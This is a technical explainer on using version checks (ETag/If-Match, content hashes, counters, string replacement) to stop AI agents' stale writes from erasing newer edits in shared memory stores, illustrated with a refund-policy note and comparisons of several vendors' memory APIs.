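# Using version checks to stop AI systems overwriting newer edits in shared memories and knowledge bases

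## How a stale write erases a newer edit, and how a version check refuses it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, some of which read and change records outside the model. Many agents keep notes in a memory store that persists across sessions, or help maintain a knowledge base that people also edit. If two writers start from the same text of a record and each saves a complete new version, the second save erases the first writer's edit. Database engineers call the erased edit a lost update. The standard protection dates from the early 1980s. The store gives each record a version token, which identifies its current state, and applies a write only if the write includes the record's current token.

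### One note, two writers

Suppose a company keeps its refund policy at /policies/refunds.md, and an agent has been asked to add a line about gift cards. At 10:00 the agent reads version 7 of the record, which allows refunds for 30 days. At 10:02, while the agent is looking up the gift-card terms and drafting, a person cuts the refund period to 14 days and saves version 8. At 10:05 the agent writes the whole record back with the new line added and "30 days" unchanged.

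Many stores handle that last request by last-writer-wins, the rule under which the latest write to arrive replaces whatever was there. The agent's write is unconditional, so the store applies it, and version 9 has the gift-card line and a refund period of 30 days. The person's edit is lost after three minutes, though both writers got a success response. The agent never meant to set the refund period. It copied "30 days" accurately, and the figure was correct when the agent read it, so nothing in version 9 looks like a mistake.

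If both writers use conditional writes, the store applies each write only if the version token has not changed since the writer read it. Over HTTP, the store sends the token in a response field called ETag, and the writer returns it in a request field called If-Match.

| Time | Request | Response | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent: GET | 200 OK, ETag "7" | Version 7, 30 days |
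| 10:02 | Person: PUT, If-Match "7" | 204 No Content, ETag "8" | Version 8, 14 days |
| 10:05 | Agent: PUT, If-Match "7" | 412 Precondition Failed | Version 8, 14 days |
| 10:06 | Agent: GET | 200 OK, ETag "8" | Version 8, 14 days |
| 10:07 | Agent: PUT, If-Match "8" | 204 No Content, ETag "9" | Version 9, 14 days, gift cards |

The 412 response at 10:05 means the store rejected the agent's write and saved none of its text. To add the gift-card line, the agent has to read version 8 and redo its edit on top of it, because the version check doesn't merge edits.

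### What an accepted write guarantees

An accepted conditional write guarantees that the record still had the token the writer sent at the instant the store replaced the record. If every change gives the record a new token and old tokens are never reused (which depends on the kind of token), then nobody changed the record between the read that supplied the token and the write. When the store accepts the agent's 10:07 request, the request overwrites only version 8.

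That guarantee covers one record and only protects edits made before the checked write. A maintenance script that writes unconditionally at 10:08 can still erase version 9, just as the agent would have erased version 8. Every writer therefore has to go through the check. Jurkovikj (2026) includes background workers, migrations, administrator interfaces, message consumers and scheduled jobs, as well as ordinary web requests, in *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)*, an individual proposal to the Internet's standards body that is still a work in progress. The store also doesn't check whether the new text is correct, so an agent that fetched version 8 and typed "30 days" anyway would pass.

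*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard, says a server must not perform the write when the If-Match condition is false, but may still report success if the requested change appears to be in place already. This exception helps a client whose first request worked but whose response was lost. As a result, a success code can mean that the record already matches the request, rather than that the client's write replaced version 7. Fielding warns against the exception for records that several clients use as a counter or signal, because two near-identical requests are then separate events. For those records, the server does better to send 412 every time the condition is false.

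The comparison and the write must also be a single atomic step, meaning that no other write to the record can take effect between them. The obvious code does them separately. It reads the current version from the store, compares it with 7 and, if they match, sends an ordinary write. If the person had saved at 10:05, some 20 milliseconds after the comparison, the comparison would have succeeded and the write would still have erased the 14-day edit. Two agents can cause the same problem if both compare against version 7 and find a match before either writes.

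In a relational database the safe form is one statement:

`UPDATE notes SET body = '…', version = version + 1 WHERE path = '/policies/refunds.md' AND version = 7`

If the record is already at version 8, the statement finds no matching row and changes nothing, and a count of zero changed rows shows that the write was refused. Individual writes are usually atomic, which misleads people into thinking they don't need this check. AWS's *Best practices for handling concurrent updates in DynamoDB*, a guide to Amazon's database service, says that an application that reads an item and later writes it back still needs a condition, because another process can change the item in the meantime. The guide adds that the check does not work as expected between regions in DynamoDB's global tables. Those tables reconcile concurrent writes by keeping the last one, so a write in one region can overwrite another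 region's write without a version check.

A delay can also separate the check from the write. Some servers compare the token, reply that they have accepted the request, and put the write in a queue. Jurkovikj notes that a check at acceptance does not protect a change that the server commits later. The server has to keep the matched version from changing until it commits, or compare again as it commits.

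Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested how much harm the gap between check and write can do. They scripted sixteen infrastructure operations of the kind agents carry out, such as promoting a data snapshot or revoking a role, and ran them on the database PostgreSQL against a competing writer. They timed the competing change to do the most damage, placing it between the check and the write if the method left a gap there. Writing with no check produced an unsafe result in 45.5% of trials, and so did checking first and then writing unconditionally. In most of the other trials, the competing change was harmless. When the write itself compared versions, taking the expected version from the program's own record of the read, there were no unsafe writes in 3,520 trials. Because the experiment forces the worst timing every time, it shows that a separate check can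 fail completely. It doesn't show how often one would fail in ordinary use, which depends on how long the gap stays open.

### From database transactions to Web pages

The idea comes from *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981), a paper about doing without locks. Most databases at the time protected shared data by letting one process lock others out of it, as if the agent could bar everyone from the refund note until it had finished with gift cards. Kung and Robinson argued that locking may be necessary only in the worst case. In their simplest example, two processes work at the same rate on n separate objects, each picking one object at random. A lock is then useful, if at all, in about one of every n transactions, and is overhead in the rest.

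They proposed letting every transaction proceed and checking for conflicts at the end. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together. In the read phase, it reads freely and makes its changes on private copies. The validation phase then compares what it read with what other transactions have written since it began. If nothing overlaps, the write phase makes the private copies public. Otherwise, the transaction starts again. In the simplest version, validation and writing happen together in a critical section, a stretch of code that only one process may execute at a time. This is the same atomicity requirement as above. The method is called "optimistic" because it relies on conflicts being rare to be efficient. A version check on the refund note is the simplest case, in which the transaction reads one record and writes to the same one.

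In a June 1996 mailing-list exchange, Masinter (1996) suggested that an author could update a web page without locking it if the server applied the update only when the page's entity tag had not changed since the author fetched it. The first HTTP/1.1 specification included this check as the If-Match field. According to the text reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *14.25 If-Match*, the field lets users signal that an update should fail if the resource has changed "without their knowledge". Nielsen and LaLiberte (1999), in *Editing the Web*, gave an example in which Ron and Shirley both open document X, Ron saves, and then Shirley, who never saw Ron's edits, saves over them. Under the older HTTP/1.0, they wrote, the only real defence was for people to agree among themselves who would edit what. They proposed using ETag and If-Match together, with the request "treated atomically".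 When Fielding and Reschke (2014) revised the rules for conditional requests in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, they listed preventing lost updates as a purpose of using such requests with writes.

Builders of agent systems have recently adopted this method with few changes. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system for several coding agents in one workspace, which gives every file a version counter that starts at 1. Each read returns the counter with the text. When an agent writes to a file, it must state the version it expects, and the system either applies the write atomically or rejects it.

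### Why agents make it worse

A language model works from its context, the running text of instructions, tool results and its own output. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a value the agent has read stays unchanged in that context, and how the model keeps treating it as current even if the record outside has changed. Only a second read or a message about the change can correct it. At 10:04 the refund agent has "30 days" in its context and nothing there to show that the value is out of date, so more careful reasoning would not help.

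A stale write does more damage when an agent sends back the whole note, because even the lines it did not change are as old as its read. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the equivalent in program code. One agent speeds up a function in a file while another fixes a bug in a different function of the same file, both starting from the same version. Whichever saves second erases the other's work, even though the two changes do not conflict.

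A model takes seconds to minutes to reason, while the tool call that follows takes milliseconds, a difference Yang and colleagues call a temporal asymmetry. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, divides an agent's operation into three phases, read, generate and write, with nearly all the time spent generating. In Khan's constructed example, a flight-booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June, the user moves the trip to 21 June while the agent is drafting the reservation, and the agent books the 14th. Kung and Robinson considered transactions with very long read phases awkward, because validating one requires a record of everything others wrote in the meantime. They assumed such transactions would be very rare, but they are normal for agents.

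A short formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose that other writers change a record at an average rate r, independently of one another and of the agent, and that the agent takes time t between reading and writing. The number of changes in that time then follows a Poisson distribution with mean rt, the chance of no change is e^(−rt), and so

chance of an intervening edit = 1 − e^(−rt).

At six edits an hour and five minutes of work, rt is 0.5 and the chance is about 39%. For a conventional program that reads the same record and writes it back within 50 milliseconds, the chance is about 0.008%.

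| Edits by others | 50 milliseconds | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 0.00006% | 0.35% | 2.1% |
| One an hour | 0.0014% | 8.0% | 39% |
| Six an hour | 0.008% | 39% | 95% |

For an agent that writes back whole notes, each figure is the chance that the write erases somebody's edit or, if there is a version check, the chance that the check refuses the write. The check therefore turns silent losses into visible failures at the same rate, and each failure puts some of the agent's work at risk. Collisions can also happen on records that are rarely edited. At one edit a day, the chance of a collision is only 0.35% for a single five-minute task, but the chance of at least one over a hundred such tasks in a row is about 29%.

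The 50-millisecond column also shows how often the separate check from the PostgreSQL experiment could fail. If that is the gap between checking and writing, and there are six edits an hour, the check misses a change about once in 12,000 writes. That is far better than having no check, but a few trial runs are unlikely to reveal the fault. The atomic version adds only one condition to the write, so there is little reason to keep the separate check.

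The formula underestimates the chance when edits are not independent. People and agents often turn to a record for the same reason, such as a new policy or a customer's complaint, so their edits bunch together. For a record that only one agent ever writes, the chance is near zero. In Khan's experiments with GPT-4o, agents wrote on the basis of an outdated value in 1% of cases on one workload, 35% on a second and 100% on a third. Khan designed the first and third workloads to be extreme and does not offer the figures as an estimate of how common the problem is. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) also reports a test in which four agents wrote to one shared key under last-writer-wins, and edits were silently lost in all 20 trials.

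Cases from real software are harder to find. Khan reproduced one silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using an open bug report and the project's own regression test. Khan regards the search for traces from production systems as an open research question. Finding r for a particular record will probably require counting the edits in its history.

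## Choosing the version token

The store refused the refund agent's write because the agent sent "7" and the record had reached "8". The values don't have to be numbers, because the check tests only whether they are the same. A version token therefore has to change with every edit and never return to an earlier value. *Semantic Validators for HTTP* (Jurkovikj, 2026), a companion to the proposal described above, requires equal tokens to mean equivalent content but allows equivalent content to have different tokens. If unchanged text gets a new token, the store may refuse a harmless write, but nobody loses an edit.

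### What each kind of token detects

| Token | Changes when | Who issues it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer counter | Anyone saves, even with the same text | The store | A writer skips the increment, or a restore or deletion resets it |
| Content hash | The hashed text differs | Anyone who has the text | The text changes and changes back, or the change lies outside the hashed part |
| Timestamp | Someone saves and the clock has moved on | The store's clock | Two edits share a timestamp, or the clock goes back |
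| Random identifier | Anyone saves | The store | A writer skips the new identifier |

An ETag can hold any of these, and a client returns its value without interpreting it.

A counter is simple and reliable as long as the store increments it. The SQL statement shown earlier adds one to the version in the same step that saves the text. But if somebody corrects the refund period directly in the database without changing the version column, the counter stays at 7 and the agent's stale write passes the check. A database trigger, which runs on every update, can increment the counter for writers who forget. The counter also has to survive a restart. *Definition of validator weakness*, a ticket from httpbis, the working group that revised the HTTP rules, quotes an older wording of those rules that specifies an integer incremented "in stable storage".

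A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, two different texts will in practice never share one. If the store computes the hash from the current text at the moment of the check, it detects even the direct database edit. The agent's side can also compute the hash from the text it read. Anthropic's memory store for agents uses this kind of token. A hash of the note's body doesn't change when the note's owner or permissions do. A hash can also change when the content hasn't, for instance when a server sends the same JSON fields in a different order. Jurkovikj adds that a hash can reveal a short, predictable record. Someone who can see the token but not the record could hash "14 days" and "30 days" and see which one matches. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this.

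Where the designer of a store can choose, an integer counter is a better version token than a timestamp because it has no precision setting to get wrong. Zakharchenko, a developer writing on the blog of the software company Atlassian, recommends timestamps on the grounds that integers are easier to manipulate or mismanage. In Zakharchenko's example, two people tick items on one release checklist, and the database accepts an update only if the `updated_at` value still equals the one the writer read. The server generates each new timestamp, with millisecond precision. But a server can also generate integers, and a client that never supplies the new value can't manipulate either kind. Timestamp precision is also easy to lose. The example's table declares the column as plain `DATETIME`, which in MySQL-compatible databases keeps only whole seconds unless the definition specifies more precision.

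### Equal to the version read, or higher than the current one

Because numbers and times have an order, some systems accept a write when its version number is higher than the stored one. Under this ordering rule, the writer sends a number for the version it is creating, whereas under the equality rule used for the refund note, it sends the version it read.

Suppose that the person has saved version 8, with 14 days, and the agent still has version 7 in its context.

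| Rule | Number the agent sends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Must equal the current version | 7, the version it read | Refused, 14 days stays |
| Must be higher than the current version | 8, one more than it read | Refused, 14 days stays |
| Must be higher than the current version | 9, after a failed attempt with 8 | Accepted, 30 days returns |

The ordering rule looks safe in the second row, and a simple test would pass. It fails in the third row because the agent has generated a higher version number without reading anything new, and the store can't detect that the text sent with that number is old. If the version numbers are timestamps, the ordering rule becomes last-writer-wins, and the agent's first attempt succeeds because its write at 10:05 is later than the edit at 10:02.

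The ordering rule is useful when messages arrive out of order. Suppose the store sends each version of the refund note to a copy in another system, and the network delivers version 8 before version 7. The copy should discard version 7 when it arrives. This is safe because nobody edits the copy, and the store issued both numbers and had already confirmed with its own equality check that 8 replaced 7. The store itself needs the equality rule because people or agents edit the note there. Elasticsearch's sequence numbers support the equality rule.

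### Text that changes and changes back

Suppose the agent reads "30 days" at 10:00, a person changes it to 14 at 10:02, and the same person changes it back at 10:04. Programmers call this the ABA problem. The counter has gone from 7 to 9, so the store rejects the agent's 10:05 write. A hash of the text is the same as it was at 10:00, so a store that checks the hash accepts the write.

The hash works better for the refund note because the agent's text is based on exactly what the record now contains, and the write erases nothing. The counter needlessly blocks the write and makes the agent redo several minutes of work.

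A hash can't detect an edit that was later reversed, which matters when the text stands for an event. Suppose a record says "refund 881: unclaimed", and agents claim a refund by writing their name into it. Agent A reads the record. Agent B then claims the refund, pays the customer, and because of a bug sets the record back to "unclaimed" instead of "paid". The hash still matches what A read, so A's claim succeeds and the customer is paid twice. With a counter, A's claim would have failed. A could still reread the record, find "unclaimed" and pay anyway, but the failed claim would at least show that the record had changed in between. Jurkovikj recommends adding a revision number to the token wherever past changes affect whether a write is safe. For notes that only describe something, a hash is usually enough.

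### Counters that start again

Restoring a backup can make a counter repeat a version number. Suppose an agent reads the refund note at version 7 at 10:00. At 10:03 an administrator restores the store from last night's backup, in which the note was at version 6. At 10:04 a person saves a corrected refund period, which brings the counter back to 7. The agent's write at 10:05 passes the version check because the numbers match, and it erases the correction.

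Deleting the note and creating a new one at the same path has the same effect if the counter restarts at 1. An agent that read version 1 of the old note can then overwrite version 1 of the new one. In either case, the counter is no longer what Fielding calls a strong validator, which has to be unique across all versions of a record over time.

One remedy is to put a random identifier in front of the number, as in "k4x9-7", and have the store generate a new identifier whenever it creates a record or an administrator restores one. Another is to replace the number with a fresh random identifier on every save. This works because the equality rule only checks whether two versions match, not which is newer. A restore may bring back an old identifier, but it also brings back the matching text, and every later save gets a new value. Taking all version numbers from one sequence for the whole store,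 which Zakharchenko's integer option allows, protects against deletion but not against a restore that also rewinds the sequence.

### Strong and weak ETags

HTTP has rules about which tokens may protect a write. A strong ETag changes whenever the content a reader would receive changes. A weak ETag, which starts with `W/`, may stay the same through changes that the server treats as unimportant. Fielding gives the example of a weather report that changes every second, where the server can keep the same weak ETag for a while so that caches continue to use a slightly old copy.

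A server that evaluates If-Match must use strong comparison, under which two ETags match only if they are identical and both strong. A weak ETag such as `W/"7"` therefore doesn't match even another `W/"7"`. If a server kept `W/"7"` through a small spelling correction and accepted it in If-Match, an agent that writes back whole notes would undo the correction with its old copy.

The rule also creates a problem for implementers, which came up in an exchange involving Cox on the HTTP working group's mailing list. A database version number describes the data, not the exact bytes the server sends, so it seems to call for a weak ETag. But an If-Match request that uses a weak ETag cannot succeed. One questioner thought weak ETags should be acceptable here, since an update is safe as long as the underlying data has not changed. Strauss replied that a client may want to delete or publish exactly what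 it saw.

Fielding allows a server to build an ETag from an internal revision number, but a strong ETag must also change when the output changes for any other reason. A server can therefore use an ETag such as `"7-2"`, in which 7 is the record's version and 2 is the version of the output format. When a software release rearranges the JSON, the 2 becomes a 3, and the server needlessly refuses one write from each agent that is in the middle of an edit.

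Compression can cause a write to be refused even though nobody has edited the note. The compressed and uncompressed forms contain different bytes and need different strong ETags, so the refusal can occur when an agent reads one form and writes against the other. Proxies between the agent and the server may also rewrite the ETag. In the profile for agents, Jurkovikj recommends giving the editable record its own address, serving it there in a single uncompressed format, and telling intermediaries not to transform it.

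### Conditions for updating and creating over HTTP

| Request field | The server applies the write only if | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `If-Match: "7"` | The current strong ETag is "7" | Updating a record |
| `If-Match: *` | The record exists, at any version | Avoiding accidental creation |
| `If-None-Match: *` | No record exists | Creating a record |
| `If-Unmodified-Since: <date>` | The record's last change is no later than the date | Updating when there is no ETag |

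If-Match with an asterisk checks only that a record exists, not its version, so it does not prevent lost updates. The refund note exists at 10:05, so the agent's stale write would pass.

Creating a record needs a different condition because there is no earlier version to name. Suppose two agents look for /policies/gift-cards.md, find nothing, and each write a first version. Without a condition, the second write erases the first. If both send `If-None-Match: *`, the server creates the note for whichever request comes first and answers the other with 412. In a relational database, a unique constraint on the path column prevents the same overwrite, provided the writer uses a plain insert and not one that replaces an existing row.

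If-Unmodified-Since is the fallback for records that have a modification date but no ETag. HTTP dates count whole seconds, so two edits in the same second get the same date. Suppose a person saves "14 days" at 10:02:00.2, the agent reads it at 10:02:00.5, and a script changes it to 21 at 10:02:00.8. Both versions are dated 10:02:00, so the agent's later write passes the check and erases the 21. With six independent edits an hour, an agent that reads at a random moment would land between two edits in the same second only about once in two million reads. The risk is much higher when a script saves several times in quick succession and each save prompts an agent to read the record. Fielding gives clients a way to detect this risk. Each response normally includes the server's current time. If that time is at least a second later than the modification date, and both come from the same clock, no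 further edit can share the date. Otherwise, the agent can wait a second and read again.

This field also uses an ordering rule, which makes it vulnerable to clock errors. Suppose the server's clock is ten minutes fast when someone saves version 7 at 9:58, so the record gets the date 10:08. An administrator corrects the clock at 10:01, and the person's 14-day edit at 10:02 gets the date 10:02. The agent sends `If-Unmodified-Since` with 10:08, the date it read. Since 10:02 is earlier than 10:08, the condition is true and the agent's write replaces the edit. Restoring a backup can have the same effect, because it brings back an old date. A test for equal dates would have refused the write in both cases. HTTP uses exact date matching in `If-Range`, a field for resuming partial downloads, but not in `If-Unmodified-Since`.

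A server must ignore If-Unmodified-Since if the date is malformed or the record has no modification date. The write then goes ahead without the date check, so a date-formatting error in the agent's software can remove the protection without an error message. If a request includes both If-Match and If-Unmodified-Since, the server uses If-Match and ignores the date.

### Servers that demand a condition, and servers that ignore one

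By default, an HTTP server checks the version only if the client asks it to, so a script that sends a plain PUT writes unconditionally. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines status 428, Precondition Required, which lets a server refuse any write that arrives without a condition. The response should explain how to resubmit the request, for example by suggesting If-Match. Software that doesn't recognise 428 treats it as a general client error, so an old maintenance script fails visibly without erasing anything.

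When the server refuses an update with a 412, the writer usually has to redo the edit on the current version. A 428 means the request had no condition, which is a fault in the writer's software. Jurkovikj's profile also requires a 428 when the only condition is an asterisk, because an asterisk does not identify a version.

Servers don't have to support 428, and Nottingham and Fielding warn that clients cannot rely on it to prevent lost updates. Support for If-Match is also less certain than the standard suggests. Fielding writes that a server "MUST evaluate" the condition, but Thomson (2025) said on the working group's list that the "MUST" probably applies only to servers that choose to support the field. In the same discussion, Strauss (2025) explained that a server that issues no ETag for a record may ignore If-Match for that record, even if it enforces the field for others. A stricter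 server could return 412 instead.

An agent can therefore send a correct If-Match, get a success response and still have erased somebody's edit. A read response without an ETag is a warning sign, but getting one is only weak evidence that the server checks versions on writes, because servers also issue ETags for caching. A direct test is to send a real change to a scratch record with a token that was never valid. If the server applies the change, it isn't checking the token.

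Advice written for agents does not always close this gap. In *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents*, Gaikwad (2026) asks for conditional requests on reads, which save an agent from downloading unchanged data. For writes, Gaikwad asks for idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request and return the first result instead of running the request again. The profile's checklist does not include conditional writes. An idempotency key would stop the refund agent from adding the gift-card line twice after a timeout, but it would not protect the person's 14-day edit, because the agent's first request erases that edit.

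### How much one token should cover

Suppose the refund note has separate fields for the refund period and gift cards, and the store holds 500 notes. The store could keep a token for each field, each note, or the whole collection.

With a token per field, the agent can update the gift-card field while the person changes the refund period, and the store accepts both writes. But if the agent's new line reads "gift cards follow the same 30-day limit", the note now contradicts itself. With one token for the whole note, the store would have refused the second write, but it would also needlessly refuse the agent's write after a spelling correction in the title. A token per note still misses changes elsewhere, such as a new rule in /policies/exceptions.md that rules out refunds on gift cards. A single token for the whole store would detect that change, but the store would then also refuse the agent's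 write after any unrelated change.

We can calculate the downside of the wider scope with the formula from the previous section, assuming each of the 500 notes gets one edit a day, spread over four fields, and the agent works for five minutes.

| One token per | Edits that change it | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Field | One every four days | 0.09% |
| Note | One a day | 0.35% |
| Store | 500 a day | 82% |

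With a store-wide token, the store would reject about five writes in six, almost all of them needlessly. Such a token is practical only for small collections that rarely change.

The token must cover at least everything the write replaces. If the agent checks only the gift-card field's token but sends back the whole note, the check passes and the write restores "30 days". Field tokens therefore work only with writes that replace single fields. Jurkovikj's profile requires the token to cover all state whose change could make the intended edit unsafe. That is harder to apply, because the store can't detect that the agent's sentence about gift cards depends on the refund period. For notes in ordinary prose, where any sentence may depend on another, one token per note is a reasonable default. Separate fields are worth the trouble when several writers often update unrelated parts of one record,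 such as a status and a contact address.

An HTTP ETag belongs to one form of a note at one address, so an agent that reads the refund policy as a web page cannot use that page's ETag to update the JSON record behind it. Jurkovikj's *Semantic Validators for HTTP* proposes a second pair of fields, Semantic-ETag and If-Semantic-Match, which use one token for the underlying content in all its forms. The proposal is still a draft, and servers that don't support If-Semantic-Match can ignore it. The draft therefore forbids clients to rely on the field unless they know that the server enforces it for that record and that kind of request. Until servers do, the agent should read the JSON record before editing it and use that record's ETag for the update.

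## Checking what a memory store enforces

Hosted memory stores for agents often use their own request fields in place of ETag and If-Match, so developers have to look for the version check in each product's documentation. They also have to find out which routes enforce it. Most stores accept changes by several routes, such as an API, a web console, a directory of files or a background job, and a check on one route doesn't stop a stale write through another.

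A vendor may document a check for a route, warn that writes can overwrite each other, or do neither. If the documentation has neither, it is safest to assume the route is unprotected until a test shows otherwise.

### Anthropic's API

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes memory stores in Managed Agents, its service for running agents. Each store holds text documents, called memories, at paths such as /policies/refunds.md. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a precondition called `content_sha256`, which a program can attach to an update. Its value is the SHA-256 hash of the text the writer read, and the store applies the update only if the current text has the same hash. For the refund note, the request looks like this:

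`{"content": "…", "precondition": {"type": "content_sha256", "content_sha256": "<hash of the 30-day text>"}}`

If a person has cut the refund period to 14 days in the meantime, the hashes differ and the store returns status 409, Conflict. HTTP's own conditional fields would produce a 412. According to Anthropic's *Memories*, the reference for this part of the API, the error doesn't include the memory's current text or hash. The program has to request the 14-day version separately before the agent can redo its edit.

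The program also has to read the error's type, because a 409 can have different causes. A `memory_precondition_failed_error` means the text no longer matches the hash. A `memory_path_conflict_error` means a new or renamed memory would collide with an existing memory's path, and rereading the refund note won't fix that.

The server hashes the text as it stands, so a program can compute the same hash from an exact copy. If a tool strips a trailing line break before the program computes the hash, the store will reject the write even though nobody has edited the note.

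Anthropic makes one exception to the check. If the memory already has exactly the requested text and path, the update succeeds even when the hash is out of date. Fielding allows the same exception in HTTP, for clients that repeat a request because the first response was lost.

As in HTTP, the exception is risky when the text records an event. Suppose two copies of an agent both read "refund 881: unclaimed" and both write "refund 881: claimed". The store applies the first write. The second write arrives with an outdated hash, but its text matches what is already stored, so the second copy also gets a success response and the customer is paid twice. If each copy adds its own run number to the claim, the two texts differ and the store rejects the second write.

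The precondition is also optional. Anthropic's *Update a Memory* tells developers to omit it for unconditional updates. A maintenance script that leaves it out can put "30 days" back and get an ordinary success response. The reference describes no equivalent of HTTP's status 428 for rejecting such requests, so every program that can write to the store has to include the hash to prevent these overwrites.

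A bug can remove the precondition too. Many client libraries drop fields that have no value, so if a program loses the hash between reading and writing, it may send a valid update with no precondition. The program should stop when it has no hash to send.

### Writes through the mounted directory

Agents on this service normally change their memories with their ordinary file tools, not through the API. Anthropic mounts the store as a directory in the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment where its tools run. If the store is named "Company Policies", the refund note appears under /mnt/memory/company-policies/.

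An ordinary file write contains a path and some text, but not the hash of the version the agent read. Anthropic says in its guide that writes to the directory go back to the store and "stay in sync across sessions that share it", and that each change creates a version attributed to the session. The guide doesn't mention comparing the stored text with the text the agent read, or returning an error if the agent's copy is out of date.

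Keeping files in sync does not prevent stale overwrites. Suppose the mounted file is always up to date. The agent reads "30 days" at 10:00. A person saves "14 days" at 10:02, and the file in the sandbox changes immediately, but the agent still has "30 days" in its context. At 10:05 the agent rewrites the whole file to add the gift-card line, and the service copies "30 days" back to the store and every other session. Preventing this would take a program between the agent and the store that records which version the agent read. Anthropic may have one, but the guide doesn't describe it.

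Tensorlake's shared file system syncs promptly but still allows stale overwrites. Several agent sandboxes can mount the same file system, and Tensorlake automatically merges changes to different files. When two sandboxes change the same file, the later update to reach the server silently replaces the earlier one. A small edit normally reaches the shared copy in about a second plus upload time. Tensorlake chose this behaviour deliberately and advises customers to give each agent its own directory and each shared file a single owner. Anthropic's mount may behave differently, but this example shows that a file system can be "in sync" and still use last-writer-wins.

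Anthropic's launch announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, says that multiple agents can work on the same store at once "without overwriting each other". This is plausible for agents that write to different files, since each file is a separate memory, but the guide doesn't support it for agents that rewrite the same file. The guide advises API users to send the hash to avoid overwriting a concurrent write, which implies that the API doesn't prevent this on its own. A team whose agents share a refund note shouldn't rely on the announcement's claim.

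*Claude Managed Agents Memory Stores*, a set of public notes on the product, gives another reason to consider shared access safe: the store keeps a version of every change. But a saved version only helps someone recover the 14-day edit after they notice it is gone. The notes do recommend the hash when two agents may edit the same file.

### Delayed copies in self-hosted sandboxes

Customers can also run the sandbox on their own machines, where the directory is a local copy of the store. A worker program on the customer's side downloads the store before the agent's tools run and then keeps the copy in sync. According to *Claude Managed Agents Memory Stores*, the worker syncs after tool calls, at most once every 15 seconds by default, and once more when the session ends. A change made in one self-hosted session reaches another only after both workers have synced.

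With this delay, even an agent that rereads the note just before writing can get old text. Suppose the worker syncs at 10:01:55, a person saves "14 days" at 10:02:00, and the agent rereads the file at 10:02:05. The local copy still has "30 days". The copy can also fall more than 15 seconds behind when an agent spends five minutes drafting, because the agent makes no tool calls in that time to trigger a sync.

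When both the local file and the stored memory have changed, the store will refuse the worker's stale file if the worker sends the hash of the text it originally downloaded. If the worker uploads the file unconditionally, the person's 14-day edit is lost. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* refers operators to separate instructions for configuring the sync and handling conflicts, which they should read before letting several sessions write to one store.

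Even a correct check at this point comes late, because the agent's file write has already succeeded locally. The agent may have told a customer that the policy is updated before the worker contacts the store. If the store rejects the final sync, the agent can't redo the edit because its session has already ended.

When people also edit the notes, it is better for the agent to use the mount only for reading. In Anthropic's own cloud sandboxes, a store attached as `read_only` rejects file writes. The developer can then give the agent a separate tool that submits edits through the API with the hash. The agent can still have a second, writable store for notes that nobody else changes.

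### A version number for the whole memory

Vectara, which also hosts agents, gives each agent one learned memory with a version counter. According to Vectara's *Update agent memory*, every successful update replaces the entire memory and increases `memory_version`. A writer can send the version number it last read as `expected_version`, and the store returns a 409 if that number is no longer current. As with Anthropic's hash, leaving the field out makes the update unconditional.

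The counter detects a change that someone later reversed, but a content hash doesn't. The counter also produces more needless refusals, because one number covers everything the agent has learned. If the refund policy is in the same memory as notes on shipping and tone of voice, a correction to the shipping notes blocks the gift-card edit.

Lost responses also need more care with Vectara's store than with Anthropic's. Suppose the agent sends its edit with `expected_version` 7, the store saves it as version 8, and the response never arrives. When the program repeats the request, version 7 is out of date and the store returns a 409. Vectara doesn't describe an exception for when the stored text already matches the edit. The program has to reread the memory and look for its own line, because if it assumes somebody else made the change, it may add the gift-card line twice.

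### Matching a string instead of a version

Some stores have no version token but let an agent replace one piece of text with another. Letta, a platform for agents with persistent memory, stores text in memory blocks that several agents can share. Letta's *Shared memory* lists three editing tools and rates each for concurrent use:

| Tool | What it does | Safe with several writers, according to Letta |
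|---|---|---|
| `memory_insert` | Adds text | Yes |
| `memory_replace` | Replaces a particular string | Mostly, since it fails if the string has changed |
| `memory_rethink` | Rewrites the whole block | No, the last writer wins |

With `memory_replace`, the agent supplies the text it wants to change and its replacement. The edit fails if the original text is no longer in the block. The original text therefore works like a version token for the part of the block it covers, but this check doesn't detect changes elsewhere in the block.

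Suppose the refund note contains the line "Refunds: 30 days." and the agent wants to replace it with "Refunds: 30 days, including gift cards." The result depends on what a person does to the note while the agent is working:

| The person's edit | String replacement | Version counter for the whole note |
|---|---|---|
| Changes "30 days" to "14 days" | Refused | Refused |
| Adds "Gift cards are never refundable." at the end | Accepted, and the note contradicts itself | Refused |
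| Corrects a spelling mistake in the title | Accepted, and both edits survive | Refused needlessly |
| Changes "30 days" to "14 days" and back | Accepted | Refused |

In the second row, nobody loses an edit, but the note now both allows and forbids refunds on gift cards, so the answer a customer gets will depend on which line the next agent relies on. A version check would have made the agent read the person's new line before finishing its edit. String replacement works well for lists of unrelated facts, where it avoids the needless refusal in the third row. For a policy, where one sentence can change the meaning of another, a version check on the whole note is safer.

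The length of the string matters too. Suppose the agent gives only "30 days" as the text to replace, but before the edit runs, a person changes the refund line to "Refunds: two weeks." and adds "Exchanges: 30 days." The string now appears only in the exchange rule, so the edit produces "Exchanges: 30 days, including gift cards." Quoting the full refund line would have made the edit fail. Quoting the whole note would be as strict as comparing hashes, but the agent would have to reproduce every character, and the store would refuse the edit if it made any mistake.

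String replacement also has to be atomic. If a tool fetches the block, replaces the string in its own copy and saves the whole block, it can erase an edit that somebody made to another line in the meantime. Letta's rating covers a change to the target string, but its guide doesn't say whether the search and the save happen in one step.

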